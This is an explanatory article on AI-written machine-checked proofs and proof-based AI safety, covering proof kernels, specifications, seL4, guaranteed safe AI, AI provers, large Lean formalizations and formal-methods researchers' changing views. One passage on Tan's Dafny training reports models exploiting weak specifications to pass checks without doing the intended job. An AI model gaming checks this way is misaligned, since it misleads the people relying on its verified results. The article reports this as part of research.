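# AI theorem proving since 2024 and changing views of proof-based AI safety

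## What is a machine-checked proof, and what would proof-based AI safety prove?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Mathematicians use such proofs to confirm theorems. Engineers use them for *formal verification*, which means proving that a system has a stated property, such as that a compiler never changes what a program does. *Formal methods* is the field that builds and uses mathematical tools for specifying and verifying software and hardware. Its researchers were trying to verify operating systems as early as the 1970s, but people had to write the proofs by hand, and the labour limited formal verification to a few critical systems.

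AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs, including, in November 2026, one of the Riemann hypothesis. This matters to a group of AI safety researchers who want mathematical guarantees that AI systems will not cause serious harm. The usual practice is to test a system and see what goes wrong. How much AI-written proofs help these researchers depends on whether the hard part of a verification project was finding the proof or stating what to prove.

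### Proof assistants and their kernels

A *proof assistant* is a program, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, that checks proofs written by people or AI systems. The user writes a statement and then a proof, usually as a script of *tactics*, which are commands like "do induction on n" or "simplify both sides". Tactics can be elaborate programs, but nobody has to trust them, because each one produces a low-level proof in the basic rules of the logic. The *kernel*, a small part of the proof assistant, then checks that proof and accepts or rejects it. In Lean, according to *The Lean Language Reference*, the kernel does nothing except check these low-level proofs, so a bug in a tactic can't get a false theorem accepted.

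A sceptic can go further and write a separate checker. A proof assistant meets what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. As *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) explains, whoever writes such a checker can distrust the supplied proof completely. It therefore doesn't matter who or what found the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it does no harm if a language model hallucinates nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

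Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. To check a proof, the kernel confirms that the rules of the logic permit each step. Finding one requires choosing the right step at every point from an enormous number of candidates, often with no sign of how far off the end is. The search is even harder for software that handles unbounded data. Most of the interesting questions about such software are undecidable, as Donaldson (2026) notes in a memoir of two decades in and around formal methods, so no algorithm could answer all of them even with unlimited time. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare finding a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, where it is easy to confirm that you're holding a needle. They add that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a checker.

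The Riemann hypothesis gives a feel for the gap. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof since 1859, and the one that Levent Alpöge released, found with Anthropic's Claude, runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker got through the whole thing in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in a little over three minutes on 64. (Lean's own kernel uses a single thread and takes much longer. "Easy" is relative here, and the full set of checks calls for roughly 100 gigabytes of memory.)

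### The statement and the proof

A *formal statement* is the exact claim that a formal proof establishes, together with the definitions the claim rests on. The kernel can check whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the statement matches what people meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of a claim that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The claim is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because a false statement can be well formed.

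People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. Accidentally making the statement too *weak* is worse, because then a proof exists, perhaps a very short one, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

Reading the statement can be quick or very slow. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state, using definitions that experts have vetted in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. According to the Xena post, a recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib because the library lacked the concepts.

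### A sorting routine that sorts nothing

When the claim is about a system, the formal statement is a *specification*: a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Suppose someone wants a verified program f that sorts lists of numbers, and writes:

> For every list l, the output f(l) is in order.

Now let f be the program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. "In order" means that no element comes before a smaller one, and the empty list has no elements, so it is in order. The program therefore meets the specification on every input, and the proof takes about a line. But the program doesn't sort, since it returns the empty list when given 3, 1, 2.

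The standard repair, in Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* (a chapter of an online textbook that teaches verification in Rocq), adds a second condition:

> For every list l, f(l) is in order *and* f(l) is a permutation of l.

A permutation contains the same elements, each the same number of times. A looser condition would let wrong programs pass. If the specification only requires an output of the same length, the program can return 0, 0, 0. If it requires the same elements but ignores how often each occurs, the program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The ordering condition is needed too, since without it a program could return its input unchanged. Mistakes are easy to make even at this level. The course notes *Week 9* give the correct two-part specification but also suggest that returning the empty list would satisfy the permutation condition alone, which is true only if the input is empty.

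The textbook proves that a real sorting program, insertion sort, meets the repaired specification. Insertion sort builds the output by putting one element at a time into its place. One lemma shows that inserting an element into an ordered list leaves the list in order. Another shows that insertion adds that element and loses none of the others. Induction on the length of the list extends these results from a single insertion to the whole sort.

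For plain numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one correct output for each input, but they don't limit running time. If the list contains patient records sorted by age, the conditions also don't determine which of two forty-year-olds comes first, and the hospital would have to decide whether that matters. The textbook follows its proof with exercises on *specification validation*, which means testing or reviewing a specification to see whether it captures what people intended.

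### What still has to be trusted

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it is said to mean: the kernel, the definitions, the specification and the assumptions. Lean's manual lists what remains even after its strictest checking procedure. The logic must be sound, the checkers must not all share a bug, and the statement must not mislead the people who read it. (The same manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, alongside deliberate attempts to trick the user. That is a rule about precautions and no comment on what models intend.)

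The kernel is the most reliable part of this, though bugs found in 2026 caused alarm. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs, and a short spike of them turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Lean's developers responded with more independent checkers, including some that come with a proof that they never accept a false theorem. The people who certified the Riemann proof ran it through several of these. They treated the theorem's statement separately, since no checker can vet it. For that, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) relies on experts in Lean and number theory.

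### Why proofs were expensive

The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor. This kind of kernel is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a proof that its C code does what its specification describes. The proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of code.

People often quote 20 person-years for the seL4 proof. That excludes writing the software, which took about 2 person-years. Around 9 of the 20 went into research, tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and about 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives about 25 person-years, but that also includes design, documentation and code. The group thought that doing it all again would take less than 10 person-years.

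Kleppmann's estimate of half a person-day of proof per line of code includes the work of building seL4's whole toolkit. It also divides by all 8,700 lines, though the proof left out 1,200 lines, mostly start-up code. Without the toolkit, the proof took 11 person-years for 7,500 verified lines, or about a third of a day per line, which is still far too much work for ordinary software.

Most of the effort on seL4 went into *invariants*, facts about the system's internal data that every operation has to preserve. The team proved over 150 of them, and because many depend on one another, changes to the code are hard to re-verify. Adding one feature that altered less than 5% of the code took around a person-year of re-verification. CompCert, a verified C compiler, also needed long proofs, and Donaldson counts more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler.

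The top-level specification of seL4 took about four person-months, roughly a sixtieth of the effort that went into the proof. On those numbers, the proof was by far the main bottleneck. But an operating-system kernel is relatively easy to specify, because its engineers already knew fairly precisely what each operation should do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known attempt to carry this approach over to AI is *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues named and defined in May 2024. A system in this family comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and three components produce it:

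- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It has to cover every future effect that bears on safety, erring on the side of caution where it can't be exact.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. Ideally a society would settle the level of risk by collective deliberation.
- A *verifier* shows that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The result may be a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.

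The sorting example needed no world model because its specification only related inputs to outputs. A specification like "never cause a person to come to harm" relates outputs to *outcomes*, so somebody has to describe how the world responds to those outputs.

The guarantee is only as good as that description. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for n steps in the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Then one should believe that the system will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 10,000 steps, the same valid proof gives a bound of about 99% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in ten thousand.

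They rank the options for each component from weakest to strongest. For the verifier, the options range from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for humans to read. For the specification, the strongest option is a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts, but they acknowledge that even "never give harmful advice" is very hard to formalise. Critics doubt that the world model and the specification are feasible at all for general-purpose AI.

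### Three things one might prove something about

"Proving an AI safe" can mean proving something about the neural network, about software that an AI wrote, or about a container around an AI, and these are very different projects.

A trained network is a large, fixed arithmetical formula, so theorems about it are possible in principle. For example, one can try to prove that small changes to the pixels of a given image never change the label. But most properties people care about have no formula. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. One way around this is to specify safety for the whole car rather than for the pedestrian detector, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues take from the formal-methods researcher Sanjit Seshia. The proof then needs a simplified mathematical model of the network, and finding a good one is a research problem.

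In *vericoding*, an AI writes a program together with a machine-checked proof that the program meets a given specification. The theorem is about the program, not the network that wrote it, so it would be just as true if a person had written the program and proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C to Rust, with a proof that the new version behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security hole. Making proofs easier to produce helps most directly here. But if a bank gets verified payment code from an AI, the proof doesn't show what the same AI will do with its next task.

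A container is the hardware and software that limit what an AI can reach, whatever the AI computes. Proposals include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. Donaldson and collaborators have begun a similar project, Keystone, which aims to build verified infrastructure for serving language models, so its proofs concern the software around the model. Containers are attractive because the proof can hold however the AI inside behaves. The seL4 proof already holds for any program that runs on seL4, including malicious ones. But it assumes that the hardware works, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware. A container also doesn't protect against bad advice that its operators allow out.

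### Who is arguing

Formal-methods researchers build proof assistants and other verification tools, and have learned over decades how much work these tools take to use. Machine-learning researchers train the models, including the ones that now write proofs, and mostly judge them by measured performance. AI safety researchers study how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The three communities overlap a good deal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has co-authors from formal methods, including Seshia and Clark Barrett, and from machine learning, including Yoshua Bengio. Its lead author, David Dalrymple, was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which now funds Keystone.

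## How far has automated theorem proving come since 2024?

In July 2024 the best AI prover could solve some olympiad problems for gifted school pupils. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came just over two years later. AI systems have also become much better at proving software correct, though on hard, realistic tasks even the best still fail more often than not.

### How an AI prover works

An AI prover is built around a language model, a program that learned to write text by training on enormous amounts of it. The model receives a formal statement and writes a complete proof or just the next few tactics. Lean then runs the proof. If the proof fails, Lean returns an error message showing where it broke and what was left to prove at that point, and the model uses the message to try again.

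Brute force is a reasonable strategy because the kernel rejects wrong proofs. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports that Goedel-Prover, an open prover, made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 25,600 is right is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁵⁶⁰⁰, or about 92%. This assumes the attempts are independent. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is smaller. The same strategy would be nearly useless for proofs in English, because somebody would have to read thousands of bad proofs to find the good one. DeepSeek-Prover, another open system, treats the possible steps as branches of a tree and backs up when a branch leads nowhere.

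The kernel's verdicts also train the model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model practises on problems and gets a numerical reward for each attempt, here 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Tan uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model attempts the same problem several times and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

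> score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If the kernel accepts 4 of 16 attempts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof scores about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The training program uses these scores to make the model slightly more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones, without anyone marking proofs by hand. But if all 16 attempts fail, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

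Developers therefore need a great many problems that the model can solve some of the time, but people have written far fewer problems in Lean than in English. Developers can produce more through *autoformalization*, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical or technical text into a formal language. Google DeepMind used a language model to translate a large collection of problems written in ordinary language into Lean, then trained its prover AlphaProof on the translations. Mistranslated problems can still be useful for training. If the translator drops a condition, the result is a different problem, but the prover can still learn from a correct proof of it, unless the mistake made the problem trivial.

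Converting a whole paper is much harder. The translated statements now have to mean the right thing and fit together. Papers skip steps that any expert can fill in, but Lean needs every step. Papers also rely on earlier work that may not have been formalized yet. No model can write all of this in one go, so the system has to split the job.

Lean makes it easy to split a proof into parts because an author can write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should go. An agent (a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools) can state two lemmas, leave both unproved, and prove the main theorem from them. If Lean accepts this, the theorem follows from the lemmas, and other agents can work on each lemma separately or split it further. The plan fails if any lemma is false, so it helps to look for counterexamples early.

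Tan measured how much this kind of structure helps on a pilot set of programming tasks in Lean. With the same model, simply retrying after errors solved 46.2% of the tasks, while splitting them into subgoals and repairing the failed parts solved 69.2%.

### From olympiad medals to open problems

The first widely noticed result came at the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where AlphaProof and a separate geometry system earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants get nine hours in total.

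A year later this was no longer exceptional. Aristotle, a prover from the start-up Harmonic, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with Lean-checked proofs. General-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold that summer, but they wrote their proofs in ordinary English and human graders marked them. Tan reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of university-level problems in formal languages. According to a timeline published by Lean, AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam competition, an exam for North American undergraduates.

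Competition problems are a limited test, since somebody has already solved them and the solutions are fairly short. By January 2026, AI systems were also contributing to Lean proofs of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. Tan credits Aristotle with solving some of these problems independently, but Lean's timeline describes the work as collaboration between people and AI.

### Formalizing known proofs

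Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. It ran to 129 pages and drew on a large body of earlier work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard started a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem in Lean, which he and others expected to take years. Anthropic's Claude formalized it in 11 days in August 2026.

The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, built with outside collaborators. Prove2Me keeps a graph in which each node is a theorem statement and each link shows that the proof of one theorem uses another. An agent can use the graph to see what still needs proving without having to remember the rest of the project. The platform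 stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation. It also keeps a plain-English description of every statement, so agents can find and reuse what others have proved.

Dozens of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, reviewed each other's, and proved them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, describes how agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, for example, one agent told another that a claim in its plan was wrong, and the second checked, agreed, and dropped its planned route. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, though the agents adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and a related one.

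The agents badly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major component, a theorem by Barry Mazur, would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate. It's more than five times the size of Mathlib. The agents produced about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At $50 per million tokens, that output would cost $300,000, not counting the text the agents read. This is a rough guide to what an outside customer might pay, and Anthropic's own costs were probably lower.

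Hobbyists can take on smaller projects. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days. But checking a very large proof still takes powerful hardware. Buzzard writes on Xena that his own machine quickly ran out of memory on the Fermat code, and that he could compile it only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

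In October 2026 the start-up Axiom used AI agents to formalize an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a plan of 108 milestones, which they broke into about 380 smaller tasks, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

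Axiom had to correct errors in the published proof as well as transcribe it. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses. Axiom considers 34 of its departures from the literature noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned a component called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a 1986 proof of this theorem relied on a claim that fails for one group, PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to get around the problem, which involved proving a new theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published the alternative argument along with the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

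An AI system can now find errors in a very long argument from the human literature and help repair them. But both projects had an enormous advantage because people had already worked out the overall strategy.

### Proving new theorems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with new results from an internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the papers fall into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group covers roughly one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. That average seems to include only the successes, so the thinking time per new theorem would be higher if failed attempts were counted.

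Only part of the release is machine-checked. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the papers came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves around 250 papers, or a third of the total, with Lean code for the main result. Three papers turned out to contain a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts the months of expert guidance Levent Alpöge gave Claude on the Riemann hypothesis with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the approach, which carries over ideas from a simpler setting where mathematicians had already proved an analogue of the hypothesis. Near the end, Claude got far ahead of him. On 20 November he released the proof only as Lean code, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

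The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the one in Riemann's original problem. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running four separate checks on the code's 175,187 files, and all four finished without errors. The theorems depend on about 1.5 million definitions and lemmas, and on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

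Five days later, a much shorter version appeared in the repository *lsernau/grh-lean*. It has 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. The original's length therefore mostly reflects how the AI wrote it, and the same may well be true of the 13 million lines for Fermat and the 43 million for finite groups.

Mathematicians knew that the Riemann proof was correct well before they understood it. Rubinstein wrote a guide with AI help, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It still relied on the Lean code for thirteen intermediate claims, which it did not prove in readable form.

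Lean may also help AI systems find new proofs. Anthropic's researchers often have Claude formalize a result while it is still working on the proof. They think Claude uses the partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it might run a numerical simulation.

### Programs that come with proofs

Tan gives several reasons to expect the same methods to have more trouble with software than with mathematics. There is far less verified code than formal mathematics to learn from, the possible proofs are less structured, and somebody has to work out a specification for each program. Almost all the published tests supply the specification, so their scores measure how well AI can write programs and proofs once people have decided what to prove.

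The best-known scores come from *Provably Safe AI*, a talk the physicist Max Tegmark gave in November 2025. In his group's vericoding tests, where people supplied the specifications, AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Much of the difference in results between languages probably comes from the tools. In Dafny, the programmer attaches conditions to the code and an automated solver works through the routine logic, so the programmer only has to add help where the solver fails. In Lean, the author has to supply more of the argument. Lean can express a wider range of mathematics, but that doesn't help on tasks that Dafny's solver can already handle.

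Tan, whom Tegmark supervised, tried to improve on such scores by training open models with reinforcement learning in Dafny. Success initially rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that weak specifications had inflated the score. The models had been exploiting them by writing code that met a specification without doing the intended job. With the faulty tasks removed and several rounds of feedback per task, training still produced a large improvement, from 9.7% to 31.1%.

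### The gap between tests and proofs

AI systems write a lot of code that passes its tests, but tests can't show whether most of it is correct. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, it passes k randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 therefore has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 such tests.

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, measured how often a model can prove its own code correct. It used VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with a specification and tests. The model wrote a program from the specification. If the program compiled and passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification. If those failed, the model had another 50 attempts to prove the program wrong by finding an input where it violated the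 specification.

Claude Opus 4.6 proved 15% of its programs correct, and GPT-5.1 proved 19%. Another 60% of Claude's programs and 53% of GPT-5.1's passed every test but were neither proved correct nor proved incorrect. On VeriBench, which has 153 harder tasks, each model proved only one program correct.

These figures show that proving code was much harder for these models than writing it. Most of the undecided programs may well be correct, and the models never proved that a program which had passed its tests was wrong.

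These results also reflect a small token budget. Amrollahi and colleagues capped each reply at 4,096 tokens, so 50 attempts at a proof used about 200,000 tokens at most, compared with six billion for Fermat's Last Theorem. Both models were also several generations old by the end of 2026. Splitting tasks into subgoals helps even without a better model. Tan's system did this with VERINA tasks and solved 7 of 42 that simpler methods had failed to solve. But its early results were weak on tasks from a real code base, a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses.

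### Proofs about real system designs

The most recent scores are for proofs about the designs of large computer systems. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 265 properties to prove about systems that engineers had described in TLA⁺, a mathematical language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. Each task gives the AI the model and the property, and the AI has to find the whole proof.

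One of the tasks is about etcd, a database that keeps identical copies of its data on several servers. The servers elect a leader in numbered rounds called terms, and the AI must prove that no term ever has two different leaders. This is hard to prove directly, because having had only one leader so far does little to rule out a second one later in the term. The AI has to find a stronger fact that every possible step preserves. An accepted proof used the fact that each leader has votes from a majority of servers and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share at least one server, so two different leaders in the same term would require a server to have voted for both, which the one-vote limit rules out.

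Invariants like this took up most of the effort on seL4, so TLAPS-Bench comes closer than most tests to measuring the labour that made formal verification expensive. Cheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's models on 70 of the properties, giving each model three tries. The costs and times below cover all three tries, including failures.

| Model and effort setting | Properties proved (of 70) | Model cost | Agent time |
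|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 31 | $329 | 99 hours |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 25 | $98 | 30 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 30 | $1,086 | 67 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 24 | $373 | 21 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 15 | $5,602 | 875 hours |
| GPT-6 Luna, maximum | 7 | $31 | 88 hours |

The best score was 44%, at about $11 per property proved, which is far less than a day of an expert's time would cost. The score probably understates what the models can do on the full collection, because Cheng and colleagues drop tasks from the test set once they become too easy for AI. The score also comes from a narrow base, since 20 of Sol's 31 proofs were about two of the twelve systems.

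Spending more doesn't reliably produce the remaining proofs. On one database property, Sol cost $0.81 at low effort and $8.01 at maximum effort, and it failed at every setting. Across all the models, most failed attempts ended with an incomplete proof, often because the agent hadn't found a strong enough invariant. In 537 attempts, the agent handed the entire problem to an automated solver without breaking it up, often after it had stopped making progress on its own.

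Finding a simplification can matter more than persistence in a difficult proof. ZooKeeper, a program that helps distributed systems coordinate, has a long and complicated formal model. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs for two properties of ZooKeeper's leaders, but used up its budget without proving either. GPT-6 Astra proved both after simplifying the problem by treating recorded votes and certain messages still in transit as the same kind of claim of support for a leader.

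Outside the scored test, Cheng and colleagues also used AI agents to prove properties that nobody had proved before, including all the stated properties of several write-ahead logs, the records that let a database recover after a crash. These proofs apply to the mathematical model of each design. Showing that the running code follows the design would need a separate proof.

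## How have formal-methods researchers changed their views?

Formal-methods researchers who have tried recent AI systems mostly agree that proofs now take much less effort to produce. They disagree about whether ordinary software will come with proofs, and none of those discussed here thinks that people no longer have to decide what to prove. Nearly all their statements concern software or mathematics, so someone could accept them all and still doubt that anyone could prove a general-purpose AI system safe.

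### The case against verification in 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was bound to fail. Their main argument was about trust. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it in other work, finding mistakes along the way. They thought nobody would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, and that an automatic verifier wouldn't help because programmers would have to take its verdict on faith.

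They also argued that verification wouldn't be worth the effort for programs that change. Altering one line can break a large program unpredictably, so they saw no reason to expect the new version to be easier to verify than the old one. On that assumption, a program that changes every month needs sixty verifications in five years, each taking as much work as the first.

Their third argument was that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to a formal specification has to be informal too, and no proof can cover it. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. And when a program fails, developers often adjust the specification and the program, each in light of the other, which makes a proof that the two agree weaker evidence that either is right.

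Leslie Lamport, who later created TLA⁺, replied in a *Letter to the Editor*. Lamport thought that the paper made some excellent observations but offered a false choice between engineers who ignore verification completely and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. (There were, Lamport admitted, quite a few of those.)

By 2010 many researchers had lowered their aims. Donaldson (2010), then working on verification at Oxford, called the 1979 paper wonderful and agreed that proving a whole program correct was a dream. He recommended checking *assertions*, small claims about one point in a program, such as that a number stays within a certain range. If an assertion can fail, a good tool shows the programmer a run in which it fails. Programmers can understand these examples, argue about them and learn from them, so Donaldson thought this kind of verification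 did have a social process.

Lipton, one of the original critics, returned to the subject a few years later in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019). He had mixed feelings about the paper but still wanted to know who proves that the specification is correct.

### From proofs to random testing

Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015. His most sustained attempt to make them practical was GPUVerify, a tool that checks graphics-processor programs for *data races*. A data race occurs when two threads (strands of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory location without coordinating, and at least one of them writes to it. These programs can run thousands of threads, far too many to analyse together. But a race involves only two, so GPUVerify analysed an arbitrary pair and made cautious assumptions about what the others might do to shared memory. Because the pair was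 arbitrary, proving that it couldn't race proved the same for every pair.

GPUVerify handled most of the programs in public benchmark collections and found several real races, but its speed was unpredictable. Switching between the automated solvers it relied on could change its speed dramatically, and even simplifying a program sometimes made the proof much slower, often for no apparent reason. Its cautious assumptions also caused false alarms when a program's safety depended on values that other threads had written.

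When Donaldson gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked whether they could trust the compilers that translate these programs for the graphics processor. His group investigated by *fuzzing* the compilers, which means testing them on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. An undergraduate built a fuzzer that found more than 50 compiler bugs. A later tool, GraphicsFuzz, took a program that draws an image and rewrote it at random in ways that shouldn't affect the picture. If the picture changed noticeably, the compiler had a bug, so nobody needed to know what the correct picture was. GraphicsFuzz found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that the group tried. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. Google bought the resulting company in 2018.

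Donaldson always found formal methods more interesting than fuzzing, which can't show that a program is free of bugs, but he moved to fuzzing because it worked on real software and formal methods mostly didn't. His return to formal methods in 2026 therefore carries more weight than the enthusiasm of someone who never left. He isn't disinterested, though, since he now has public funding for a verification project, Keystone.

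### Four kinds of scale

Donaldson dates the change to the best models of late 2025, in his case Claude Opus 4.5. He had never used Lean, but with AI help he quickly completed a sizeable Lean proof about random data generation. In his memoir, he divides the old difficulty of scaling up formal methods into four problems, and he expects AI to help with some much more than others.

Proof scale is the length of the proof someone has to write. One study Donaldson cites suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a statement ten times as long needs a proof about a hundred times as long. It's also hard to know how close a proof is to being finished. A minor lemma may turn out to need an extra condition, which the author then has to account for in every theorem that depends on the lemma. Donaldson thinks AI helps a great deal here. Researchers now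 routinely formalize results that only a few specialist groups would have attempted a few years ago.

Algorithmic scale concerns tools that verify a system automatically by exploring its possible states. Ten components with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰ combined states, and each additional ten-state component multiplies that maximum by ten. Some tools can skip equivalent states, but the reduction can be enormous if all the components are interchangeable and much smaller if they form a ring.

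Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes this, since a language model can't reduce the number of states. He expects it to help in smaller ways, such as repairing proofs that break when a solver's behaviour changes. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have reported that production code in Dafny sometimes stops verifying after small edits that seem unrelated to the proof.

One objection is that finding proofs is also intractable in general, yet AI has become good at it. Donaldson answers that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a worst-case search problem. If he's right, AI may sometimes avoid the algorithmic limit by replacing a search with a proof. The proof about etcd's leaders did this, since its argument about overlapping majorities covers every reachable state without visiting each one.

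Tool scale is the work of making a method handle real programming languages, with their macros, libraries and build systems. Academic researchers often lacked the skills for this work, and universities gave them little credit for it. AI makes prototypes much easier to build. Donaldson leaves open whether it will do the same for high-quality software that has to last.

Team scale is the difficulty of finding enough experts and dividing the work among them. Donaldson found language models enormously useful for learning Lean. He still predicts fewer deep experts, because he thinks deep knowledge comes partly from being lost for a while, but he expects many more people to know enough to be effective.

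Donaldson also cites AI in response to the 1979 argument about changing programs. There is growing evidence that language models are good at *proof repair*, which means updating a proof after the code changes. If AI can keep proofs up to date, re-verifying a modified program takes less work than starting again, and the argument is much weaker. He does not claim the same for specifications, and thinks that reviewing and testing them, including by fuzzing, matters more now than before.

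### Trying it out

In 2025 Mike Dodds, who works at the formal verification company Galois, was teaching himself Lean. He found it frustrating and tried some AI models that researchers had built to prove theorems. None of them really helped. They could only work on one theorem at a time, but most of his trouble came from earlier decisions, such as a definition under which a theorem he later needed was false.

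Dodds then used Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, to try to formalize a 2009 paper he had co-written about concurrent programs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how he gave instructions and the agent wrote almost all of the Lean. The agent completed about half of the plan, in 2,535 lines, and Dodds was very surprised. As late as 2024, people who wanted to formalize a paper in Lean had to learn to do it themselves, interest one of the few experts, or give up.

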